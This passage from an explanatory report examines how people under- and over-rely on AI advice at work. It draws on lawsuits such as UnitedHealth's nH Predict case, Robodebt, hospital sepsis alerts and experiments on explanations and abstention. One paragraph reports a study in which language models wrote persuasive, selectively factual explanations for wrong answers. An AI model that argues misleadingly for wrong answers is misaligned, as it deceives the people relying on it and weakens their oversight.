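People can also lose standing by relying on AI. In experiments by Meyers and colleagues, supervisors were much less likely to trust a report if the employee had used AI. A specialist who expects this reaction has a reason to avoid AI, or to reject its advice where others can see.

David Almog tested whether people sacrifice accuracy to avoid looking dependent on AI. In his field experiment, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online labour platform categorised images, once before and once after seeing an AI recommendation. Almog told them truthfully that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, and warned them that it might miscategorise images that look easy to people, so that one strange error would not destroy their trust. When an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed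 worse.

The workers had good reason to switch to the AI's answer more often. If a worker sorting images into two categories is right 70 per cent of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, the AI is right in about 71 per cent of their disagreements. When they disagree, keeping her own answer to look confident makes her more than twice as likely to be wrong as switching would.

People may disregard AI advice because of how they might appear, even when other people's opinions have no financial consequences for them. Participants did so in an online experiment described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), and their performance suffered. Some of the underreliance that researchers find in professionals may therefore come from a wish to protect their image rather than a low opinion of the AI.

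Farid's bonus scheme can represent this pressure with different numbers. Suppose his supervisor thinks that anyone can copy a screen and wants engineers to use their own judgement. Farid now gets 70 points for following correct advice and 20 for following wrong advice, but 100 for a correct override and 40 for a wrong one. By overriding, he loses 30 points if the software is right and gains 80 if it is wrong, so he comes out ahead on average whenever he is more than 27 per cent confident that the software is wrong. He would therefore override many recommendations that he thinks are probably correct.

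*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision maker who prefers the AI to be wrong, whether or not his own final answer is correct. If he is right, the AI's mistake makes him look superior, and if he is wrong, he shares the blame with it. With this person in charge, a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions because he relies on it less. A less accurate decision maker can also improve the result, so the most skilled specialist is not always the best person to put in charge of an AI.

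The evaluators in these experiments were judging something different from the managers in the experiment by Kremer and colleagues, so the findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Kremer's managers set a bonus for a decision and could compare it with the AI's recommendation. The other evaluators judged a person's ability or whether to trust their work, and reliance on AI could suggest that the person had contributed little. Who chose the AI may also matter. An employee who overrides a system that his employer bought appears to be questioning the employer's judgement, whereas one who chooses to use a chatbot may appear to be avoiding work. No experiment described here compared these two situations directly.

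Some employees hide their use of AI when it damages their standing. HEC Paris (2025) describes a study of ChatGPT use in consulting firms, which involved 130 mid-level managers. ChatGPT improved the quality of analysts' work, but when firms left its use to individuals, managers undervalued the analysts' effort and analysts hid that they had used it.

An engineer could feel both pressures in the same week. He might openly follow the company's planning tool because overriding it is risky, but not mention that a chatbot helped him write his own estimate.

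## When procedures give automated output the final word

A planning tool can come to set a firm's delivery dates without anyone deciding that it should. In the delivery-date example, suppose managers can at first use the tool's date or ignore it. The firm then makes that date the default on the order form, so a manager who changes nothing promises it to the customer. Because some managers change dates carelessly, the firm starts to require a written reason and a director's signature for each change. Later, to find out whether the tool is worth its price, the firm begins to report how often each manager departs from the tool's date. The director questions the managers who do so most often, and most of them stop changing dates. Each step had a sensible purpose, and every manager still has the right to choose another date.

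These steps also shift the burden of proof. The engineer has to show that five months is too short, but nobody has to show that it is long enough. Suppose he is 70 per cent sure it is too short, but his only evidence is one earlier project and a phone call to the laboratory. If the director signs off on a longer estimate only when the evidence is conclusive, the customer is promised five months. If managers instead needed conclusive evidence to go below the engineer's estimate, the customer would be promised twelve months on the same facts. Evidence about forecasts is rarely conclusive, so in many cases whichever estimate is the default will stand.

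Unlike the bonus penalties at Farid's bottling plant, such rules can suppress disagreement even when no supervisor wants to punish it. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an Amazon driver who in 2019 received a delivery route with no way in or out. Leaving the route would automatically put a citation on his file, regardless of what he could see on the road. He asked his colleagues whether he should leave it anyway to deliver the parcel, or drive in circles and never deliver it. Over the next week, other drivers replied with nearly a hundred similar problems.

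Enriquez also interviewed 50 middle managers, some of whom face pressure to show that they use AI every day. She reports that when an AI tool failed to produce a usable draft, managers wrote an error-free one themselves and presented it as the tool's work. Fifty interviews can't show how common this is. Where it happens, senior leaders get false evidence that the tool works, which gives them a reason to make it compulsory.

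### nH Predict and the end of paid care

nH Predict is software that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide older Americans with their public health insurance. In a lawsuit that began in November 2023, patients and the estates of patients allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The company denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

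The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The staff who treat a patient can see how far he walks and ask whether anyone at home will help him. The nH Predict tool compares him with similar patients in a database of about six million and estimates, among other things, how long he will stay in care. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used this estimate to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended, and required employees to follow it under threat of dismissal.

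HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could still allow one patient a longer stay, but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

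When an insurer stops paying during a stay, the patient has to leave or pay while appealing. The plaintiffs say that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, which press reports have presented as a "90% error rate" for the software. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that 9,000 of the denials were wrong. But if many were wrong, appeals revealed very few of those mistakes.

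UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge. They can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish medical necessity, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says that only these directors deny coverage, after reviewing each patient individually, and that they don't rely on nH Predict.

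Even if this is accurate, the estimate could affect when a denial happens. UnitedHealth says that coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, although each coordinator chooses the final date using clinical judgement. Suppose the software estimates a stay of 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. A physician medical director may then end coverage that nobody would otherwise have questioned until day 25.

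The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has so far ruled on which claims can proceed and which documents the company must hand over. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on how these plans decide coverage. He let the other two, both contract claims, continue because UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. A court could therefore ask whether the company had followed those documents without judging whether the denials were medically reasonable. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling is not a finding that the software replaced doctors.

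In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the reported 1 per cent target influenced decisions. It does not have to disclose the source code. The order does not rule on whether UnitedHealth used the software to decide coverage.

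The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth took over the reviews when the software was introduced, it is unclear from the increase alone whether the software, the new reviewers or their instructions caused it.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denies the central allegations and points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

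### Income averaging in Robodebt

In Australia, the government treated the result of a much simpler calculation, which needed no machine learning, as final for hundreds of thousands of people. From 2015 to 2019 it ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the system divided the annual income equally among 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

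Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income was not consistent with the legislation. Staff who reviewed individual cases knew that many people on benefits had casual or seasonal jobs, so their income varied.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. In a simplified scheme, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She reports her income correctly and receives A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, for which the benefit would be only A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850, although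 she owes nothing.

Compliance officers had often obtained records from employers before raising a debt, but under Robodebt the person who received the letter had to find payslips that might be several years old. If she didn't reply, perhaps because she had moved and never saw the letter, the government treated the lack of evidence as proof of a debt and relied on her averaged income.

The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion. The government had claimed this from around 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one such debt was invalid. It then refunded the money and settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

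Automation bias explains little of why this lasted four years, because several officials had received warnings that the method was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the proposal ministers took to cabinet in 2015 did not reveal the legal problem. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials misled him about the legal advice. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging didn't prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the method. In 2018, an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

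The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, so officials who accepted the lawyers' advice would have had to explain a shortfall. Automation still mattered, because it let officials apply a bad rule to far more people than staff could have handled by hand. It also removed the step where an officer would have checked someone's payslips and noticed that she had been out of work.

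### Hospital alerts that nurses could not dismiss

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, which summarises a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Leukaemia can alter the white blood cell count, which doctors also use as a sign of infection.

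Hospital rules required nurses to follow a protocol once the software flagged a patient. Beebe needed a physician's approval to override it, and she said she could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although she knew this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

In a second case, a nurse named Hart refused to follow the protocol. Scientific American reports that a hospital's AI system had generated a sepsis alert for a woman in the emergency room, and the usual response included a large amount of intravenous fluid. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with so much fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The AI Incident Database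 names the hospital as St. Rose Dominican in Henderson, Nevada, and dates its entry February 2026.

Both accounts come from the nurses involved, and neither shows what would have happened under a different rule. Hospitals also have good reason to require a response to these alerts, because a delay in treating sepsis can kill. Suppose a hospital gets 100 alerts, of which 88 are false, about the same share as in the sepsis model Sánchez describes. If nurses could dismiss alerts without a doctor's approval, they might correctly dismiss 60 of the false ones but also dismiss 2 of the 12 real ones. That would spare 60 patients an unnecessary procedure and delay treatment for two who needed it. A doctor who checked the 62 dismissals might catch those two, so requiring approval can be worthwhile.

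Whether such a rule works depends on how quickly a nurse can get an answer. If she can draw blood in five minutes but needs half an hour to reach a doctor, she will usually draw the blood. The physician in Hart's case happened to be within earshot. The threat of discipline makes this worse, because a nurse may not ask even when she is fairly sure that an alert is false.

American Nurse reports a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest American nurses' union. Among those who worked where AI heavily directs care, 69 per cent said the algorithm routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it. The union has an interest in defending nurses' authority, and the survey recorded disagreements without checking whether the nurse or the algorithm was right.

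### Why call workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often departed from an algorithm's advice, though they also needed approval to do so. Call workers in Allegheny County decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the tool puts a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

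For some time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

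The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Even so, they investigated only 66 per cent of the cases that carried the label on screen, and they and their supervisors overrode it in the rest. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57 per cent.

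The workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the workers had recognised real problems and were not just departing from the scores at random.

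The 57 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Many of the falsely labelled cases probably had correct scores just below the threshold, and the call itself may have justified an investigation, so workers did not necessarily give in to more than half of the false labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against the score the tool should have displayed, which is only an estimate of risk, so a worker who departed from the correct score could have been right. The researchers also did not vary the working conditions, so their explanation of why overrides succeeded is informed opinion based on the data and on discussions with county staff.

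The researchers give most weight to the information workers had. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records themselves. When the fault made the tool read a family's history as blank, the correct history was still in the database. Workers had time to check it, and they knew how to read the raw records because they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival would do as well. They also suggest that a summary of the tool's inputs might have helped workers spot the fault, or persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

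Beebe knew about the leukaemia and Hart could see the catheter, so information alone can't explain the difference between the hotline and the hospitals. The call workers also had discretion they could use in practice. The county told them that the score was one consideration among several, and supervisors evidently approved many overrides. Because the county could investigate only about 45 per cent of cases, deciding against an investigation was a normal part of the job and freed staff for another family. In Beebe's hospital, an override could lead to disciplinary action.

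An approval rule therefore doesn't necessarily make an algorithm's output binding. The rule restricts workers much more if supervisors agree to a third of the overrides that workers might want than if they agree to almost all of them. An organisation that records only completed overrides can't tell these situations apart, because it doesn't know how many requests supervisors refused or how many overrides workers wanted but never requested.

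### What health insurers must now do

American regulators have responded to automated decisions about care by specifying who must decide and what they must consider. In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, published a rule for Medicare Advantage plans that applied to coverage from January 2024. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers many other health plans and insurers in the state. Both measures are much narrower than the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI in many fields.

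| | Medicare Advantage rule and guidance | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|
| What software may do | Assist with decisions, for example by predicting the length of a stay | Assist with reviews, but not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Who must decide | A physician or other suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it | Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide medical necessity |
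| What the decision must consider | The patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances |

The federal rule is mainly about coverage decisions in general. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how it applies to algorithms. Under that guidance, a plan may not end a patient's care after a hospital stay solely because software predicted that the care would be over by then, and someone must first assess the patient's current condition. CMS proposed further safeguards for AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

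If a plan follows these rules, a prediction of 17 days can prompt a review but can't justify a denial. The reviewer has to find a reason in the patient's records, for example that he can now walk safely and no longer needs daily therapy. This returns some of the burden of proof to the insurer. The patient may still have to appeal, but he can argue about his own condition instead of how he compares with six million other people.

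SB 1120 would probably not help patients like the Lokken plaintiffs, even in California. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota held that federal standards displace state laws on how Medicare Advantage plans decide coverage, and SB 1120 regulates those decisions. The plaintiffs' remaining claims depend on what UnitedHealth wrote in its insurance documents. An insurer that had promised less about who makes its decisions might have faced no claim.

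No published study seems to have tested whether either measure has reduced wrongful denials. In 2023, before the federal rule applied, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests, or about 6 per cent. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. A later fall in denials could be due to the rule, public criticism or doctors requesting different treatments. UnitedHealth Group says its care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a month after CMS published the rule, but the timing alone doesn't show that the rule was the reason.

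A rule that a clinician must make the decision is also easy to meet on paper. A separate lawsuit, which the insurer Cigna is contesting, alleges that Cigna's PxDx system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a licensed physician approved every denial without time to read the patient's notes. To check whether clinicians really decide, an inspector would need to see how long they spend on each case and how often they reject the software's suggestion, and have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

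## Changing how and when people see AI advice

Requiring a doctor to make the decision achieves little if she sees the software's answer first and nothing prompts her to look further. Designers can hide the AI's answer until she has recorded her own, show reasons for it, simplify it, withhold it entirely, or replace it with a warning to look closely. All of these changes have drawbacks, and one that stops people from following bad advice may also stop them from following good advice.

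### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. In the best-known test, published by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021, online participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some saw it only if they asked. These steps reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

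A later experiment with specialists found no such benefit from recording an answer first. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 American loan specialists to approve or refuse real past loan applications, mostly with help from an AI that estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. In about 90 per cent of cases, the specialists gave an estimate before they saw the second piece of information, which was usually the AI's advice. In the rest, they gave an estimate only at the end. Giving an early estimate had no systematic effect on their decisions or final estimates, and neither did seeing the AI's advice before the application instead of after it.

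This was a side test in an experiment about something else. Only about 600 of 6,000 decisions with AI lacked the early estimate, and the same people made decisions with and without it. Because they gave an early estimate in nine cases out of ten, they may have formed one in the rest without being asked. The result is a reason to doubt that an extra box on a form will change much for specialists who already read the file.

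Making people ask for the AI's answer may also do too little to prevent overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. They declined far less often with AI, whether they had to request its advice or it simply appeared. According to IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. People with access to AI were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly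 twice as confident.

The accuracy figures don't measure ordinary use, since the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. The missing "I don't know" answers matter more to an organisation. A manager who realises that she can't estimate a delivery date has a reason to ask her engineer, but she may lose that reason once a chatbot has given her an estimate of five months.

Cognitive forcing can also make people reject good advice, because someone who has written down an answer may defend it even when the advice is correct. Ruth, the invented insurance assessor, got 79 of 100 claims right with AI advice. Suppose that recording her first answer makes her more attached to it, so that she switches to the AI's answer on 13 of the 22 claims where that would correct a mistake, down from 18, and on 5 of the 12 where it would introduce one, down from 9. Her overreliance would fall from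 75 to 42 per cent of those 12 claims, but she would get only 78 of the 100 claims right.

Her score falls because the AI is more accurate than she is. If she alone had been right in 22 cases and the AI alone in 12, instead of the reverse, the same change in her habits would raise her score from about 73 to 78. An organisation therefore needs some idea of whether its staff or the AI is more accurate before it adds the step. It also has to pay for Ruth's time, which would be five hours per 100 claims if recording each first answer took three minutes.

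The person who takes this step also has to know enough to give a useful first answer. If the manager in the delivery-date example writes down her own guess of six months before she opens the chatbot, her guess only gives her a reason to believe the chatbot's estimate of five. If the engineer writes down twelve months before he sees the chatbot's plan, and later submits seven, the manager can see that he changed his mind and ask him why.

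### When explanations help and when they only persuade

An explanation helps people judge advice if it makes the advice easier to check. Suppose the chatbot lists every task in its five-month plan, with a duration for each. The engineer can read the list in two minutes and see that certification is missing. If the chatbot instead writes that five months is realistic because the team is experienced and the design is modular, he has little to check, though this may read better than the list. In maze experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

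The list is much less useful to the manager if she doesn't already know that the product needs certification. An explanation can make advice easier to check for someone who has the relevant knowledge, but it can't replace that knowledge.

A written explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a language model can write one for a wrong answer too. In an experiment described in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), people found wrong answers to commonsense questions more convincing after they read a model's explanation. More than 60 per cent of the explanations for commonsense questions presented facts or evidence selectively. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) points out that people tend to like written explanations of AI output, but studies often lack convincing evidence that these explanations help people detect errors.

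In August and September 2026, business websites reported a field experiment in which written explanations seemed to do harm. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), had already described the experiment, and they presented it at a conference later that year. It took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social benefit. Evaluators screened 48 entries to a health equity competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with written reasons. UMass Amherst gives a total of 3,002 pairings of an evaluator with an entry.

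*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that AI recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down more entries that an expert panel thought should go forward. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly departing from a flawed recommendation. The researchers concluded that people were reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

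*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post from the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators' decisions matched the AI's about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Among people who never saw the AI's recommendation, the figure was 54 per cent. If those figures are right, seeing the recommendation raised agreement substantially, and the reasons mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

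News reports describe all 228 evaluators as experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute says that 156 were non-expert community screeners and 72 were experts. The overall result is therefore weaker evidence about specialists than the reports imply. The study also measured correctness against the opinion of four experts, because nobody yet knew which projects would succeed. The researchers suggest that explanations might work better in fraud detection, where a tendency to reject can be useful because a firm may prefer too much caution to too little.

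*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a conference paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), also raises, more tentatively, the concern that explanations may lead evaluators to reject unconventional entries with high potential. If so, the harm would fall on the proposals for which human judgement is most useful, because a model has few similar cases to learn from.

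In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested explanations that show how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI's answer. They asked 200 people from an online research platform to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone got advice from an AI, and 102 people also saw explanations, such as how a car's age affected the estimate. They altered the data for some of the cars so that the AI was right only half the time.

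Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. People with these views switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong switches. The harmful relationship was stronger (a statistical weight of 0.43, against 0.26 for the helpful one), so finding the AI transparent was associated with a net increase of 0.17 in wrong switches. The net increase in useful switches was also 0.17, so people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

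This evidence against explanations is weaker than it may seem. The researchers decided at random who saw explanations, but measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the twelve cars. As with the Greek teachers, following the AI may have influenced the ratings, rather than the other way round. The direct relationship between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was weak, with a correlation of 0.105, and could be due to chance. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an AI's explanation, but did not test this.

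Some researchers would rather have AI argue both sides. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* proposes using language models as devil's advocates that question an AI's explanation, and the MIT Solve researchers suggest showing reasons to accept and to reject each proposal. This would at least give people a counterargument to a fluent argument. But it doubles the reading, and a manager who can't judge an argument about certification may not be able to judge the counterargument either.

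### Reporting a prediction in fewer categories

Calibrated coarsening means reporting an AI's prediction in fewer categories, with the boundaries chosen to improve decisions. For example, a loan specialist might see only whether an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is above or below 50 per cent, not the exact figure. Withholding detail can improve people's decisions if they would otherwise misuse it.

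Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 55 per cent chance of repaying, and a specialist who has read the same application estimates 35 per cent. If she averages the two, she gets 45 and refuses the loan. If she is told only that the AI's figure is above 50, and knows that such figures average 80, she averages 80 and 35, gets 57.5 and approves the loan. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything she knows, 55 per cent is the best estimate available and approving the loan is the better decision.

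The boundary should be where someone relying on the AI alone would change the decision. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong, that was a 50 per cent chance of repayment, because specialists earned the same 10-cent bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly refusing one. A lender that earned £100 on each repaid loan and lost £400 on each default should set the boundary at 80 per cent, where it would break even.

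Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions:

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact figure | 70% |
| Whether the figure was above or below 30 | 69% |
| Whether the figure was above or below 50 | 74% |
| Whether the figure was above or below 70 | 67% |

The message about 50 per cent was clearly better than both the exact figure and no AI, while the exact figure was not clearly better than no AI. The other two boundaries gave no such benefit, so the choice of boundary mattered more than the simplification. Specialists also spent about three seconds (7 per cent) less on each application with the 50 per cent message than with the exact figure.

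These specialists had an average of 12 years' experience, and this is one of the few tests with people who do similar work for a living. But it shows only that coarsening can reduce underreliance. The AI had access to everything in the application, and the specialists' own judgement added nothing to its prediction. They would have done best to follow the AI every time, which would have made 82 per cent of their decisions correct. Coarsening helped because it led them to follow the AI more often.

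Hiding the AI's exact figure could do harm where the specialist knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the loan specialist put the applicant's chance of repaying at 35 per cent because his employer had told her that it was about to close. Seeing the AI's figure of 55 would have shown her that it only slightly favoured approval, so her news should easily change the decision. A message that the figure is above 50 could also mean 99, so it makes her less likely to override the AI in the cases where she could most easily be right.

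The specialists also differed in how much information they wanted. When the researchers let all 149 choose, 69 asked for the exact figure, 45 preferred a message saying only whether it was above or below a boundary, and 35 wanted no AI. Using a statistical model, Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that fitting the boundary to each specialist's past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points on average.

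### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI system can also abstain from giving advice on some cases. Suppose software assesses 1,000 insurance claims. It gets 95 per cent of the 800 it is confident about right, and 60 per cent of the other 200. An assessor working alone gets 75 per cent of those 200 right. She would make 880 correct decisions if she accepted all of the software's advice, and 910 if it abstained on the 200 and she decided them herself.

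Evidence from medicine supports withholding uncertain predictions. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher says that when an AI was uncertain, access to its prediction made people read chest X-rays less accurately than they did without AI.

The benefit of abstention depends on whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy. In the delivery-date example, the chatbot left out certification and gave no sign that its plan might be incomplete, so a rule to abstain when unsure would not have helped. Abstention could also lead people to trust the remaining advice too much. In the insurance example, 40 of the 800 confident answers are wrong, and an assessor who thinks the software answers only when it is sure may check all 800 less carefully.

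*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested how people respond to an AI that is openly selective about when it gives advice. In an online experiment, participants made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. The researchers chose at random when the AI abstained, and all its advice was appropriate, so any difference in acceptance came from people's reaction to selective advice rather than from better advice.

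Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the AI gave it selectively, while the others tended to accept less. The researchers suggest that confident people tire of comparing recommendations with their own judgement, and are more willing to consider each one when there are fewer. Less confident people may find it harder to make an unfamiliar decision without advice. When the AI always gave advice, the self-described experts accepted less of it as the decisions went on, even though it was always appropriate. Their acceptance declined more slowly when the AI sometimes abstained.

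This is evidence that abstention can reduce underreliance among people who think they know the subject, though they may not be specialists. Because none of the advice was bad, the experiment couldn't show whether abstention makes people better at spotting errors.

### Pointing to the problem without naming the answer

A system can also flag that a decision needs care without recommending what to decide. For example, the planning tool could mark an order with a note that products of this type often miss their delivery dates, and leave the date blank. The manager would then have a reason to ask the engineer, without a five-month figure from the tool to compare with the engineer's twelve months.

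In a 2025 working paper (cited in RealKM, 2026), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal in chess, where a computer can judge every move. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it marked the same moments as important but recommended nothing (an attention signal). Players also completed some games without help.

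Attention signals, which told players only to look closely, improved the immediate move less than action signals did. On later moves without help, however, players who had received an action signal made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. After an attention signal, players slowed down and thought harder, and they also played better on the moves that followed. Overall, players did better with either signal than with no AI. Attention signals alone gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals, but less experienced players gained less from them.

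Poulidis and colleagues think that players stopped putting in effort once the AI had given them a move. The players may also have reached positions they didn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chess program's best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which a person may not find. Suppose one move gives a player a 90 per cent chance of winning with perfect play but 45 per cent with her own, and another gives her 75 and 60 per cent. An ordinary chess program would recommend the first move, but she would do better with the second. An organisation can make the same mistake by choosing a plan that only an exceptional team could carry out.

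People who get answers from AI may also try less hard once they lose access to it, even if the next problem is no harder. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse than people who had never had it. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes one trial in which participants could use GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and were then given three without it. They solved fewer of the three than the comparison group and skipped almost twice as many.

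In a second trial, performance fell most among people who had mainly asked the AI for answers rather than hints or explanations. This fits the chess result, but participants chose how to use the AI. Although the groups did equally well on a test beforehand, those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, especially as their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

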